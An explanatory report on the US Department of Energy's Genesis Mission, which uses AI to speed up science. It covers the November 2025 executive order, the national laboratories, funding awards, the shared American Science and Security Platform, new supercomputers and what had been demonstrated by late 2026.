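# The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission and its AI-for-science work across the 17 national laboratories

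## The national laboratories and the executive order of November 2025

The Genesis Mission is a United States government programme to speed up scientific research with artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump created it on 24 November 2025 by signing Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), and the Department of Energy (DOE) leads the work through its 17 national laboratories. For the first eleven weeks, little was public beyond the order, a first round of awards and preliminary agreements with 24 companies. On 9 February 2026 DOE opened a consortium that companies and universities could join, and three days later it named the first research problems in *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026). The same month, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory described its own projects, and the mission's director,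 Darío Gil, set out his goals at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington. By its first anniversary, the mission had 33 challenges and 297 research projects at 369 institutions, according to DOE's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026).

### The 17 laboratories

The laboratory system grew out of the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. As it did then, the government pays for the laboratories, and outside organisations run most of them under contract. The Department of Energy (2024) counts this arrangement among the main reasons the laboratories have lasted so well. The laboratories take on research too big or too long for a university or a company. They run particle accelerators, X-ray sources and the government's largest scientific computers, and some of them look after the nuclear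 arsenal.

Sixteen of the 17 laboratories are federally funded research and development centres, a legal category for privately operated institutions that meet a long-term research need of the government. A university, another nonprofit or an industrial firm holds the contract, hires the staff and answers to DOE for the results. DOE can change the contractor and leave the laboratory largely undisturbed. DOE's *Office of Laboratory Policy* puts the contractors' fees at under 3.5% of annual operating costs on average, and under 1% at the ten Office of Science laboratories. Federal employees run the seventeenth, the National Energy Technology Laboratory.

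This limits what an order from Washington can do. DOE expects the mission to draw on roughly 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff, most of whom work for the contractors. The department steers the contractors through research money, contract terms and annual evaluations. For Office of Science laboratories, the evaluation determines the contractor's fee and whether it can win extra years on the contract, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Science National Laboratories*.

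Each laboratory has a steward, the DOE office that oversees it. The Office of Science, which pays for most of DOE's basic research, oversees ten, ranging from Fermilab, which works almost entirely on particle physics, to laboratories that work in many fields, such as Argonne. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, oversees Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. DOE's applied energy offices, which work on nuclear power, fossil fuels, renewables and the grid, oversee the Idaho laboratory, the National Energy Technology Laboratory and the National Laboratory of the Rockies (until late 2025 the National Renewable Energy Laboratory). The office that cleans up old weapons sites oversees Savannah River.

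Congress sets the budget every year. For fiscal 2024 it gave the Office of Science $8.24 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024). About $2.6 billion of that went to materials, chemistry and related fields, and about $1 billion to Advanced Scientific Computing Research, the programme behind the civilian supercomputers. DOE's research programmes then divide their shares among the laboratories. When budgets are tight, building new machines competes for money with running the old ones, and facilities have at times operated for fewer hours than DOE considers optimal.

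Many of those machines are user facilities, meaning large instruments or computers that outside scientists may apply to use. The Office of Science has 28 of them at 13 laboratories. One is the Linac Coherent Light Source at SLAC in California, an X-ray laser that can capture the structure of a tiny crystal just before the beam destroys it. Another was Brookhaven's Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, which finished its last run in February 2026. Each facility has its own sponsor, budget and management, so a biologist who needs an X-ray source at one laboratory and a supercomputer at another has had to deal with two organisations. Much of the Genesis plan is meant to solve that problem.

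### What the laboratories had already built

DOE had earlier work to build on. From 2016 to 2024, its Office of Science and the NNSA jointly ran the Exascale Computing Project. An exascale computer performs at least a billion billion calculations a second. The laboratories bought three such machines, Frontier at Oak Ridge, Aurora at Argonne and El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, and the project worked to make them useful. Exascale Computing Project (2024) describes the project as a seven-year, $1.8 billion effort in software research, development and deployment.

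The Exascale Computing Project's managers picked 11 scientific programs, recorded each one's starting speed on a benchmark problem, and required at least six to become 50 times faster. *DOE Exascale Computing Project* (Diachin 2024), the project director's final update, reported that nine had done so, with gains from 70-fold to more than 3,400-fold. One of them, WarpX, models plasma-based particle accelerators, which could be much smaller than today's accelerators. It ran over 500 times faster on Frontier than the 2016 baseline. These are gains in computing speed on chosen problems, not in scientific output more broadly, but anyone could check them against a target fixed in advance.

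Kothe (2025), a former director of the exascale project, wrote in his slides that it had "finished with no formal next phase", with some grassroots efforts left to look after the software. Zhang (2026) reported in *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* that Gil, visiting Brookhaven on 6 February 2026, thought the project had succeeded but had centred too much on DOE's computing office, with too little attention to what physicists, chemists and biologists would do with the machines.

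The other forerunner is the Integrated Research Infrastructure, a plan to link the user facilities. The plan dates from 2020, when DOE's budget request included an initiative on integrated computing and data, and the directors of its computing programme set up a task force. Brown (2023), in *DOE’s Integrated Research Infrastructure (IRI)*, gave an example from COVID research. The X-ray laser at SLAC sent images over ESnet, DOE's high-speed research network, to a supercomputer centre at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The centre analysed them during the experiment, so researchers could see results before their time on the laser ended. Brown called this case "hand-crafted", since specialists had built the connection for that experiment and would be needed again for the next one.

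DOE planned to make such connections routine. During 2022 it brought together more than 150 laboratory staff from all 28 user facilities, and groups of them interviewed 30 scientists about the obstacles they faced. DOE's *Integrated Research Infrastructure Architecture Blueprint Activity* (2023) sorted the demand into three patterns: work that needs an answer in near real time, work that combines data from many places, and long campaigns that need steady access. It also found that policy and habit had prevented such integration as much as technology had, since facilities that had always been independent would have to agree on logins, security rules, schedules and the sharing of computer time. DOE's modest first steps in 2023 included a test network across four computing facilities and work on a common login standard.

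*DOE Launches HPC-AI-Quantum ‘Genesis Mission’ Research Platform*, in the trade publication insideHPC, called Genesis a rare case of continuity from Trump to Biden and back to Trump, because it builds on this plan. *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!*, a March 2026 slide deck by DOE engineers, shows the American Science Cloud, the part of the new platform that hosts data and models, as an extension of the Integrated Research Infrastructure. The earlier plan covered only the Office of Science, while Genesis also includes the weapons and applied energy laboratories, puts AI at the centre, and has deadlines set by the president.

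### Four kinds of AI system

The order and the laboratories' plans keep returning to a few technical terms.

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on a broad body of data, that scientists adapt to many narrower tasks. The models behind chatbots learned mostly from text, while laboratory versions learn from data such as detector signals, microscope images and genomes. Brookhaven researchers built a foundation model for nuclear and particle physics from the collider's records, in a study that used 300 petabytes (300 million gigabytes) of data. When they presented it to Gil, he said their results matched the scaling laws DOE was looking for. A scaling law is a measured rule for how a model's error falls as its data, size or computing grows. Gil regards a good one as a sign that a problem suits AI and that the team working on it should get more data and computing. Zhang reported that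 Gil also conceded that some problems lack the data and others need better AI methods than anyone yet has.

An AI agent uses tools to carry out a series of steps. It might run a simulation, read the result and choose the next simulation. DOE's slides list GRID-UNI, a laboratory project to build a base of such agents for the US power grid. Grid planning is a natural place to try them because engineers work through long series of what-if cases, each depending on the last.

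A detailed simulation of the hot plasma in a fusion device can take a supercomputer hours or days, which is too slow for an operator who has a fraction of a second to react. Researchers therefore run the simulation many times and train a fast AI model, called a surrogate, to predict its results. Diachin described a team that used simulations on Frontier to train a surrogate to predict disruptions, which are sudden losses of control over the plasma that can damage the machine. The team planned to test it in real time on DIII-D, a doughnut-shaped fusion device in San Diego. A surrogate is only an approximation, however, and it can fail badly on conditions unlike those in its training data.

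In an autonomous laboratory, software chooses the experiments, robots carry them out, and the software uses the results to choose the next round. OPAL, a biology project on DOE's list, attempts to work this way. *The Genesis Mission*, by Navin Girishankar and Chris Borges of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites a robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days, more than a typical doctoral student would run in four years. The figure doesn't show how many of those experiments were worth doing.

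### What the order requires

In Section 1 of the order, which gives its purpose, Trump wrote that the country was in a race for dominance in AI and needed an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The government would use its scientific datasets, which he called the world's largest such collection, to train foundation models and create agents that test hypotheses and automate research.

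Gil himself pointed out the main limit of the comparison with the Manhattan Project four days later. In *Under Secretary Gil’s Letter to the Community*, Gil (2025) reminded DOE's staff that the original was a secret project under federal direction alone. The private sector now carries out two-thirds of the roughly $1 trillion the country spends on research and development each year. Companies are also building AI supercomputers that cost tens of billions of dollars each, whereas DOE used to consider machines that cost billions impressive. Partnership with them, he wrote, was "our only path to success". Girishankar and Borges see a deeper difference in that the wartime generation had an emergency that overcame resistance and could found new institutions, whereas Genesis has to reform old ones in peacetime with limited resources. They seem right, since the order founds no new laboratory and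 gives nobody emergency powers.

Section 2 divides the leadership. The Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, carries out the mission within DOE, sets its priorities and must bring all the DOE resources the mission uses into one secure platform. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies through the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body for that purpose. This wording allows both DOE and the White House to claim to lead the mission. In July 2026, when more than 15 agencies had joined, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) described it as led by the White House. DOE's anniversary fact sheet in November described it as led by DOE in coordination with the science adviser.

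In *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (2025), Bahrad Sokhansanj and Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, noted that DOE is the only department with specific tasks, which makes the coordination of the others "more aspirational". They expected that coordination to depend on Congress adding or redirecting money. The order's text supports their view, since it requires participating agencies to use the platform for work on the mission's challenges but does not require any agency to participate.

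Section 3 concerns the American Science and Security Platform, the combined system that the Secretary must set up and operate. It has six parts:

1. Computing power, from the laboratories' supercomputers and from secure cloud systems, sufficient to train large models and run simulations.
2. AI frameworks for modelling and analysis, including agents that explore possible designs, evaluate experiments and automate workflows.
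3. Computational tools, such as predictive models, simulations and software that optimises a design.
4. Foundation models for particular scientific fields.
5. Secure access to data, whether open, proprietary or government-curated, along with synthetic data from DOE's own computers.
6. Tools for experiments and manufacturing that AI directs or assists.

Gil described the finished system as a closed loop. In a search for a better alloy, for example, an agent proposes candidates, a surrogate model rules out most of them, a supercomputer simulates the rest in detail, and a robotic laboratory makes and tests the few that remain. The measurements then join the dataset, and the models learn from them before the next round. The laboratories had examples of nearly every step before the order, which added the requirement that the steps connect across laboratories and for many users.

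Data may be the hardest part to deliver. Girishankar and Borges observed that even DOE's laboratories operate on different networks, that universities usually keep the data their researchers collect at DOE facilities, and that many large projects share data with foreign partners. Combining these data requires compatible software, legal agreements, and trust, which an executive order cannot create. The order partly allows for these difficulties by requiring the Secretary to provide the six parts only "to the maximum extent practicable and consistent with law".

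Section 4 requires the Secretary to draw up at least 20 science and technology challenges of national importance. They must span priority domains that include nuclear energy (fission and fusion), quantum information science, semiconductors and other microelectronics, critical materials, biotechnology, and advanced manufacturing. The order allows other domains, and DOE's February list also had challenges on the power grid and particle accelerators. The science adviser then works with other agencies on a longer list, and the Secretary reviews the challenges every year.

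Section 5 covers work with outsiders. The Secretary must write standard partnership agreements and set rules for who owns inventions from AI-directed experiments and how users are vetted. The science adviser is to set up fellowships, internships and apprenticeships, some of them at the national laboratories.

Most of these duties have no date. The ones that do run from the day Trump signed.

| Time limit | Date | What the Secretary of Energy must do | Section |
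|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 23 January 2026 | Send the science adviser a list of at least 20 challenges | 4(a) |
| 90 days | 22 February 2026 | Identify the computing, storage and networks available from government and industry | 3(c) |
| 120 days | 24 March 2026 | Identify the first data and models to use, and plan how to add datasets from outside DOE | 3(d) |
| 240 days | 22 July 2026 | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities that AI could direct | 3(e) |
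| 270 days | 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate an initial working version of the platform on at least one challenge | 3(f) |
| One year | 24 November 2026 | Send the president the first annual report | 6(a) |

Five of the six deadlines are for a list, a plan, a review or a report. Only the 270-day deadline involves a working system, and the Secretary need only "seek to demonstrate" it on a single challenge, if funding is available. The order sets no penalty for missing a deadline. DOE published its challenges on 12 February, 20 days after the first deadline, but it may not have been late, because the deadline was for delivering the list to the science adviser, not publishing it. The adviser then had 30 days from delivery to review the list and coordinate a longer one with other agencies. The White House announced the longer list on 22 July 2026, about five months late on a strict reading,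 though the order's wording is loose enough that the 30 days might apply only to the review.

DOE sends the annual report to the president through the science adviser and the White House budget director. The report must cover six topics: how well the platform works; how far the laboratories have integrated their facilities; who uses the platform, including students; what the research has produced, including measurable advances, publications and prototypes; the results of partnerships with companies; and what further authority or help the mission needs. The order does not require DOE to send the report to Congress, publish it, or use an outside evaluator.

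The order also omits the mission's best-known promise, to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Trump wrote of multiplying the return on research spending but gave no figure. The target comes from DOE's press release of the same day, *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). Gil's letter then halved that deadline to five years for the national laboratories. The Secretary therefore has no legal duty to report on the target that the mission's leaders quote most.

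### Money and legal force

The order commits no money. Seven passages make its instructions depend on congressional appropriations, including those on the platform demonstration, the funding competitions and the fellowships. The order assigns only one cost, requiring DOE to pay for its publication.

This is normal, since a president can direct how departments use the money and powers they already have but cannot create new ones. Sokhansanj and Arnold therefore read the first year's tasks as an exercise in defining the mission and showing what DOE could do with existing means. They did find one source of money that seemed to fit, although the executive order does not mention it. Section 50404 of the budget law that Congress passed in July 2025 gave DOE $150 million, available until September 2026, for "transformational artificial intelligence models". It directed the department to organise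 scientific data with private partners and to build AI models from them.

If there is little new money, DOE has to fund the rest of the mission from its other work. Girishankar and Borges expected losers as well as winners: research programmes that give up funds to build the platform, laboratories whose operations it disrupts, and scientists who lose supercomputer time. They also doubted that DOE could easily hire the specialists it needs, because AI companies pay far more and because budget cuts and departures had already strained the laboratories' staff.

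A later president can revoke an executive order with a signature, which is a risk for a programme with a ten-year goal. In June 2026 Gil told Axios that for the effort to last, Congress would have to appropriate more for research and pass a bipartisan law establishing the mission (Axios, *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). In November 2026 he was still calling for more money, telling the trade outlet FedScoop, "We are limited by funding" (Wilkinson, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, 2026). Congress had not yet passed the 2027 budget, and the laboratories were running on stopgap funding at the previous year's level.

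### Darío Gil

Gil came to the government from IBM. He grew up in Spain, arrived in the United States as an exchange student for his last year of high school and stayed. According to the Stevens Institute of Technology's *Stevens Alumnus Darío Gil '98 Confirmed as DOE Under Secretary of Science*, he earned a degree in electrical engineering from Stevens in 1998 and a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, joined IBM in 2003 and became director of IBM Research in 2019. He is best known for quantum computing. In May 2016 his team became the first to put a quantum computer online for anyone to use.

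He also sat on the president's council of science advisers during Trump's first term, and in 2020 he joined the National Science Board, which governs the National Science Foundation. In 2024 he became the board's chair, the first from industry in three decades. His habit of working across companies, universities and government shows in the letter to DOE's staff, most obviously where he insists that the mission cannot succeed without private computing.

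Trump announced Gil's nomination as DOE's under secretary for science on 16 January 2025, four days before taking office (Axios, 2025). A Senate committee heard him in April and approved him, but the nomination then stalled for months while the parties fought over Trump's nominees in general. In September the Republican majority changed the rules so that the Senate could vote on nominees in batches. *Senate Confirms Slate of Stalled Science Nominees* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that the Senate confirmed Gil on 18 September in a group of nearly 50, by 51 votes to 47 along party lines. The vote reflects the dispute over the batch more than any view of Gil.

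The order allows the Secretary to delegate the daily running of the mission to a senior political appointee. Wright chose Gil on the day Trump signed the order. Gil's office covers DOE's basic research, including its supercomputing, and he is the department's principal adviser on science. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, however, belong to the NNSA, whose head, Brandon Williams, is an under secretary of equal rank. Under the arrangement described in DOE's slides from March 2026, the NNSA pays for its own teams on the platform and would handle the security-related challenges outside the department's open call for proposals.

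## The December 2025 awards and the shared platform

DOE announced the mission's first funding on 10 December 2025, sixteen days after Trump signed the order. DOE's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) put the total at more than $320 million and described the awards as the start of work on the American Science and Security Platform. National laboratories won most of the money. Strategic Partnerships, a consultancy that tracks government contracts, listed the largest awards by amount.

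| Award | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| AI investments | $87 million | Preparing data, building models, and automating laboratories |
| SciDAC institutes | $78.8 million | Mathematics, software and machine learning for supercomputers |
| SciDAC in basic energy sciences | $47.6 million | Computing projects in materials and chemistry |
| American Science Cloud (AmSC) | $40 million | The shared system that hosts data and models |
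| Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon) | $30 million | A group of laboratories that builds AI models for science |
| User facilities | $30 million | Research to speed up work at the large shared instruments |

These six add up to $313.4 million. The rest probably went to smaller awards in particle and nuclear physics, such as a Michigan State University project on nuclear calculations that appears in Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne receives DOE funding to advance AI for science*.

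The $87 million covers the widest range of work. The Department of Energy's list has 31 entries, including a Brookhaven project on humanoid robots for laboratories and several "digital twins" of fusion devices. A digital twin is a software model of a particular machine, which operators update with data from that machine. One entry, from Los Alamos, still has "A White Paper" in its title, which suggests that DOE put the list together in a hurry. DOE cautions on its award lists that selection only opens negotiations and does not commit it to pay.

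### Older programmes under a new name

Little of this began with the executive order. Sixteen days is too short to write a call, collect proposals and review them. SciDAC, short for Scientific Discovery through Advanced Computing, is a long-standing DOE programme that pairs mathematicians and computer scientists with the people who use supercomputers. DOE opened the call for SciDAC institutes on 20 December 2024, a month before Trump took office, according to insideHPC's *DOE Issues $75M SciDAC Funding Opportunity* (2024).

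DOE posted the calls for AmSC and ModCon on 22 August 2025 and gave the laboratories 24 days to reply. The ModCon call, *The Transformational AI Models Consortium* (Department of Energy, 2025), therefore predates the mission by three months. Together the three calls account for $148.8 million, nearly half the announced total. Zhang judged in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025) that the package mixed new initiatives with AI programmes DOE had already planned.

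Some of the $320 million may not be for AI. The Department of Energy (2025) lists five projects for basic energy sciences, and three of them have titles about quantum calculations that do not mention AI. Those teams could still use AI methods, but the total is better described as spending on scientific computing than as new spending on AI.

The July 2025 budget law paid for part of the package. It gave DOE $150 million for AI models and the NNSA $115 million to speed up its own missions with AI. The Department of Energy's *The American Science Cloud (AmSC)* (2025) assigned $40 million of the law's money to AmSC and described ModCon as its companion under the same section of the law. DOE said the $87 million group combined money from the law with ordinary 2025 funds, but didn't give the split. Even if DOE put its whole $150 million into the December round, at least $170 million must have come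 from regular appropriations. The NNSA was at an earlier stage, and Zhang reported that it asked for outside ideas on AI for national security a week after the order.

### Who builds what

Broadly, AmSC makes data and models available and provides the computers that run the models. ModCon builds the models and develops methods for preparing their training data.

Oak Ridge leads AmSC under Georgia Tourassi, who runs the laboratory's computing directorate. The Department of Energy's award list also names Fermilab, Lawrence Berkeley and the Thomas Jefferson National Accelerator Facility (Jefferson Lab) in Virginia. Other laboratories take part through them. Papka (2025), who leads Argonne's part, put Argonne's share at $4 million. By March 2026 the department listed 17 "infrastructure partners", the computing centres, data stores and networks that AmSC has to connect. They include systems at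 the Idaho laboratory, the National Energy Technology Laboratory and the National Laboratory of the Rockies, so AmSC already reaches beyond the Office of Science. None is at Los Alamos, Livermore or Sandia, because the NNSA pays for separate teams.

In the August call, DOE told applicants to plan for $40 million and to say what they could add with $75 million. It awarded $40 million. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The American Science Cloud for Transformational AI and Accelerated Discovery* gives the project's dates as 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026. One year is short for a system meant to last decades, and in its call DOE envisaged the project continuing well past its first grant.

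Rick Stevens, a computer scientist at Argonne, leads ModCon. He is also deputy to Brian Spears of Livermore, the mission's technical director, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). ModCon's teams make reusable parts and help the groups working on particular scientific problems to use them. Some teams set data standards, build AI tools that clean up old files, and search the laboratories for useful data collections. DOE's slides call these searchers "data detectives". Others work on the models, including how to test them, keep them secure, and make them reason across text, images and measurements. One team drafts short standard agreements so that a company and a laboratory can begin work without months of legal negotiation.

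DOE describes the intended models as "self-improving", a phrase from the budget law. In a laboratory, this can mean something fairly ordinary, such as a model that learns from experiments it helped choose. ModCon has a team on AI self-improvement, but Zhang pointed out that the law's money was mainly for cleaning and preparing scientific data. DOE was also still working out what role companies would have. That November, the Department of Energy (2025) asked outsiders how to structure a public-private consortium and how to train models on sensitive data without exposing it.

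### The layers of the platform

The platform uses existing supercomputers, storage and scientific instruments, the ESnet network, and rented space in commercial clouds. AmSC adds software that makes these resources look alike to users. A program that runs at Argonne may fail at Oak Ridge because the two centres have different processors, libraries and rules for submitting jobs. Containers, which package a program with the software it depends on, solve part of this problem, but programmers must still adapt their code to different processors.

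AmSC also offers a common application programming interface (API), a fixed set of commands that one program can send to another. A script could use it to reserve computer time, fetch a dataset and start an instrument, so a scientist wouldn't have to fill in a form at each facility. DOE had asked for a "cloud-like" system, meaning one where the user doesn't need to know which machine does the work.

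Oak Ridge's design connects the existing centres and leaves most data in place, which avoids slow transfers. The collider records in the Brookhaven study came to 300 petabytes, which would take about 278 days to copy over a dedicated link of 100 gigabits a second. It is usually easier to send a small program to the data. But every centre must then recognise the same users and honour the same permissions, which the centres found hard to arrange in their earlier work on the Integrated Research Infrastructure.

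The data layer needs the most human labour. A file of X-ray images may be nearly useless to anyone but the team that took them, because the detector settings are in a notebook and only a team member remembers the calibration. To make the file ready for AI, curators have to attach that information, convert the units, mark faulty readings and record who may use the data. Gil told the House Science Committee in December 2025 that DOE would have to do this "discipline by discipline and field by field".

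DOE has started to pay for that work directly. Its *Invited Applications* (2025) offered up to $5 million per award for nuclear physics datasets and asked for documented expert knowledge to accompany them. The problem exists within laboratories as well as between them. Scott Godwin of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Federal AI Enters a ‘Storming Phase’ Under the Genesis Mission* (2026) that his laboratory alone had more than 500 computing environments, run by different people under different processes.

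The layer above the data is a catalogue of models, some from companies and some from the laboratories, that users can run or adapt. In August 2026 DOE started a project to build open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It is developing the first, Genesis-Science-1, with Arcee, an American AI company.

The next layer consists of agents, software that has to break a request into steps, send each step to a suitable tool, monitor the results and stop a run that goes wrong. One example is Osprey, agent software from Lawrence Berkeley for particle accelerator control rooms. Reichel reported a plan to deploy it at seven laboratories. An accelerator has thousands of interacting settings, so operators could use help with routine adjustments, but a bad command can make users lose their beam time. Such software needs hard limits that the agent cannot change.

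Instruments and robots are the hardest parts of the system to integrate. A supercomputer can run any program that meets its rules, whereas a robot arm that handles samples at an X-ray source needs the right gripper, a known starting position and someone to refill the tray. The API can start the robot, but the laboratory still has to build and maintain the setup around it.

### One request, from question to retraining

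Suppose a university chemist wants a protein that captures terbium, a rare-earth metal, from mine waste and leaves similar metals behind. This is a real problem, and in his late summer 2026 newsletter Gil credited AI with helping Brookhaven scientists find two biomolecules that capture terbium. The numbers below are illustrative.

The chemist logs in once and types the question. An agent searches the data catalogue for known metal-binding proteins and proposes 100,000 variants. It must then estimate how tightly each one would bind terbium. A detailed simulation of one variant might take two hours on part of a supercomputer, so simulating all of them, 200 at a time, would take about six weeks.

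So the agent simulates 500 variants, which takes six hours, and uses the results to train a surrogate. If the surrogate needs a hundredth of a second per variant, it gets through the other 99,500 in about 17 minutes. It should also estimate how uncertain each prediction is, because the agent needs this to choose the experiments. A common rule scores each candidate *x* as

*a(x) = μ(x) + κσ(x)*

where μ is the predicted performance, σ is the uncertainty, and κ sets how much the search values learning something new. Take κ = 1. A variant with a predicted score of 8 and an uncertainty of 0.5 gets 8.5. One with a predicted score of 7 and an uncertainty of 2 gets 9, so the agent tests it first, although it looks worse. If the agent always picked the highest prediction, it would keep testing close relatives of proteins it already understood.

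An automated laboratory then makes a few dozen of the proteins and measures how well they bind. Some will bind less well than the surrogate predicted, perhaps because the simulation left out the acidity of the waste. The surrogate alone could not have revealed such an error, because it was trained on the simulation and reproduces its mistakes. The measurements, including the failures, go into the dataset with a record of the experimental conditions. The agent then retrains the surrogate and begins another round.

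Nearly every step in this story already exists somewhere. Supercomputers have run such simulations for decades. Gil told the House committee that DOE had already built some workflows in which supercomputers conduct experiments autonomously and act on the results. Researchers at SLAC made the digital twin of an accelerator more than a million times faster and connected it with the laboratory's X-ray laser in real time, according to his newsletter. The newsletter does not include the faster twin's accuracy, which matters just as much to an operator. Brookhaven is introducing closed-loop laboratories for its critical minerals work.

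Most of the connections between these steps are still only planned. For the chemist's request to run as described, a dataset at one laboratory, a simulation at a second and a robot at a third would have to accept the same login, permissions and description of a sample. Someone must also decide whose work waits when a robot needs two hours on a fully booked supercomputer. AmSC's plan includes headings for these decisions, such as "allocations" and "risk ownership". In March 2026, a DOE-wide group was still developing the cybersecurity plan and the rules for vetting users.

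The loop also shows why large speed-ups shrink in practice. Gil told the committee that AI models could be 100, 1,000 or even 10,000 times faster than traditional systems, which is plausible for a surrogate compared with the simulation it replaces. But if one round takes four days of computing and six days of laboratory work, making the computing 1,000 times faster cuts it to about six minutes and still leaves the six days in the laboratory. The whole search becomes only about 1.7 times faster. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which gives the total speed-up as 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) when a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster. With *p* at 0.4, no value of *s* can bring the total above 1.67. Further gains have to come from speeding up the laboratory work, and robots can't shorten the time that cells take to grow.

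### The new machines

According to DOE, its El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora supercomputers already held the top three places in the Top500, the standard ranking, in November 2025. The new machines serve a different purpose, and DOE is acquiring several of them in a different way.

Oak Ridge is to have two machines, both with AMD processors. Lux is a cluster for AI work, and Discovery is a larger general-purpose machine from HPE that is to follow Frontier. Wikipedia's article *Genesis Mission* gives 2026 as the expected date for Lux and 2028 for Discovery. When AMD announced the two machines in October 2025, it put the combined public and private investment in them at about $1 billion.

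Argonne's two systems, Equinox and Solstice, come from a partnership with Nvidia and Oracle. As of October 2025, Equinox was planned to have 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors and Solstice 100,000. Lawrence Berkeley is to receive Doudna, a Dell machine with Nvidia processors that will replace its current system, Perlmutter. DOE's timeline also includes a successor to Argonne's Aurora, still known by its working title, ALCF-4.

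In the past, DOE has usually specified a supercomputer years ahead, held a competition and paid the winner. For Lux and Discovery, it described an arrangement in which the companies supply the machines and the capital, the laboratory hosts them, and both sides share the computing power. This gets hardware into the laboratories sooner than a normal purchase and needs less money from Congress at the start, but DOE gets only part of the computing time. Laboratory scientists need to know the size of that share, which can't be worked out from the headline processor count.

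The announced dates don't establish which machines are running. DOE's March 2026 timeline has bars marked "operations" for Lux, Equinox and Solstice, but also for Discovery, which was not due for another two years. The bars show planned operations, with Lux and Equinox scheduled earliest.

#### Why AI machines use less exact numbers

Lux, Equinox and Solstice are built mainly for AI, which can use much less precise arithmetic than most simulations need. A computer stores each value in a fixed number of binary digits, or bits, and rounds off what doesn't fit. Most scientific simulations use 64 bits, which limits the rounding error to about one part in 10¹⁶. The error can reach one part in 2,000 in the common 16-bit format and one part in 16 in some 8-bit formats.

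A simulation usually cannot tolerate such errors. It advances in many small steps, each starting from the rounded result of the last. It also often has to find a small difference between two large quantities. For example, 1.0003 minus 1.0001 is 0.0002, but in the 16-bit format both numbers round to exactly 1, so the computer returns zero. If that difference represented the pressure driving a fluid, the simulated fluid would stop moving.

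Training an AI model tolerates more rounding error. The computer estimates each correction to the model from a random sample of the data, so the correction is noisy even before rounding. It also spreads the corrections over millions or billions of adjustable numbers, where many small errors cancel. Engineers still keep the most sensitive calculations, such as long sums, at higher precision.

A 16-bit number needs a quarter of the memory of a 64-bit one and a quarter of the time to move. The circuit that multiplies it is also many times smaller, so a chip designer can fit far more of these circuits on the same chip. This is also why AI companies quote such high speeds. Nvidia gave Equinox and Solstice a combined 2,200 exaflops, or 2,200 times the exascale threshold. Frontier's official score of a little over one exaflop is for 64-bit operations, so the Argonne pair would not run a climate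 or plasma simulation 2,000 times faster than Frontier.

The terbium request needs both 64-bit and low-precision arithmetic, because the low-precision model learns from data produced by 64-bit simulations. A laboratory that bought only AI machines would eventually run short of trustworthy simulations to train on.

### What DOE had shown by late 2026

In FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (February 2026), Gil promised a "minimum viable product", the simplest usable version of the platform, before the end of the year. He said his teams had already shown him demonstrations with built-in defences against AI-driven attacks.

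The prototypes that outsiders could examine belonged to individual laboratories, and one of the clearest was Brookhaven's. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Do Robots Dream of Electron Beams?* describes how a team at its X-ray source, NSLS-II, quickly set up a prototype robot and let it run an autonomous experiment overnight. The team wants robots that staff can move between instruments, because a fixed machine suits only one kind of experiment. This is useful progress on the hardest layer of the platform, but the work involved one instrument at one laboratory and didn't test any connection between laboratories.

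DOE presented the platform at a summit in Washington on 22 July 2026, 30 days before the order's deadline for an initial operating capability. DOE's agenda allotted Spears 15 minutes for the presentation. According to CDO Magazine, the platform will offer users a single login that accepts accounts from partner institutions, a gateway to the leading commercial AI models, simulation agents, laboratory datasets, and open protocols for connecting their own tools.

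Tourassi told FedScoop that her team had set out to create a single login. Separate logins had held up earlier attempts to link the facilities. Some laboratories were less involved than others. Johney Green, the director of Savannah River, said his staff had concentrated on the research challenges and looked forward to using the platform "as it emerges".

Whether this met the deadline depends on how strictly one reads the order, which told DOE to seek to demonstrate the capability on at least one national challenge. A login and a gateway are necessary for that, but setting them up isn't work on a challenge. A 15-minute demonstration is also weak evidence of a working system, because the presenters choose what to show. In a stronger test, an outside scientist would bring a new problem and work on it using computers and instruments at two or more laboratories.

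The NNSA has a rival candidate for the first demonstration, a system called Aires Tide, which it took from design to flight testing using AI, supercomputers and 3D printing. It called the result "the first tangible demonstration of the platform" and said the process cost a fifteenth as much as traditional manufacturing and was seven times faster. Aires Tide is a finished object that flew, but it is less clear what this shows about the platform. 3D printing can cut costs and delays without any AI, and the weapons laboratories had powerful computers and experience of working together long before Genesis. To credit the platform, one would need to know which of its shared services the designers used and how long the same team would have taken without them.

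On this evidence, DOE had an early version of the platform's entrance by the August deadline, along with a hardware project that the NNSA attributes to the platform. The evidence that DOE had an initial operating capability for a particular challenge is much weaker. DOE's own descriptions are inconsistent. On 18 September, four weeks after the deadline, its main page on the mission still described the platform as something it "is building". Another DOE page, *The Genesis Mission Platform*, describes it as a system that already integrates supercomputers, experiments, data and production.

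Demand for the platform will grow because the White House expects the other agencies in the mission to use it too. Those agencies bring medical, space and other data that the energy laboratories have never had to manage.

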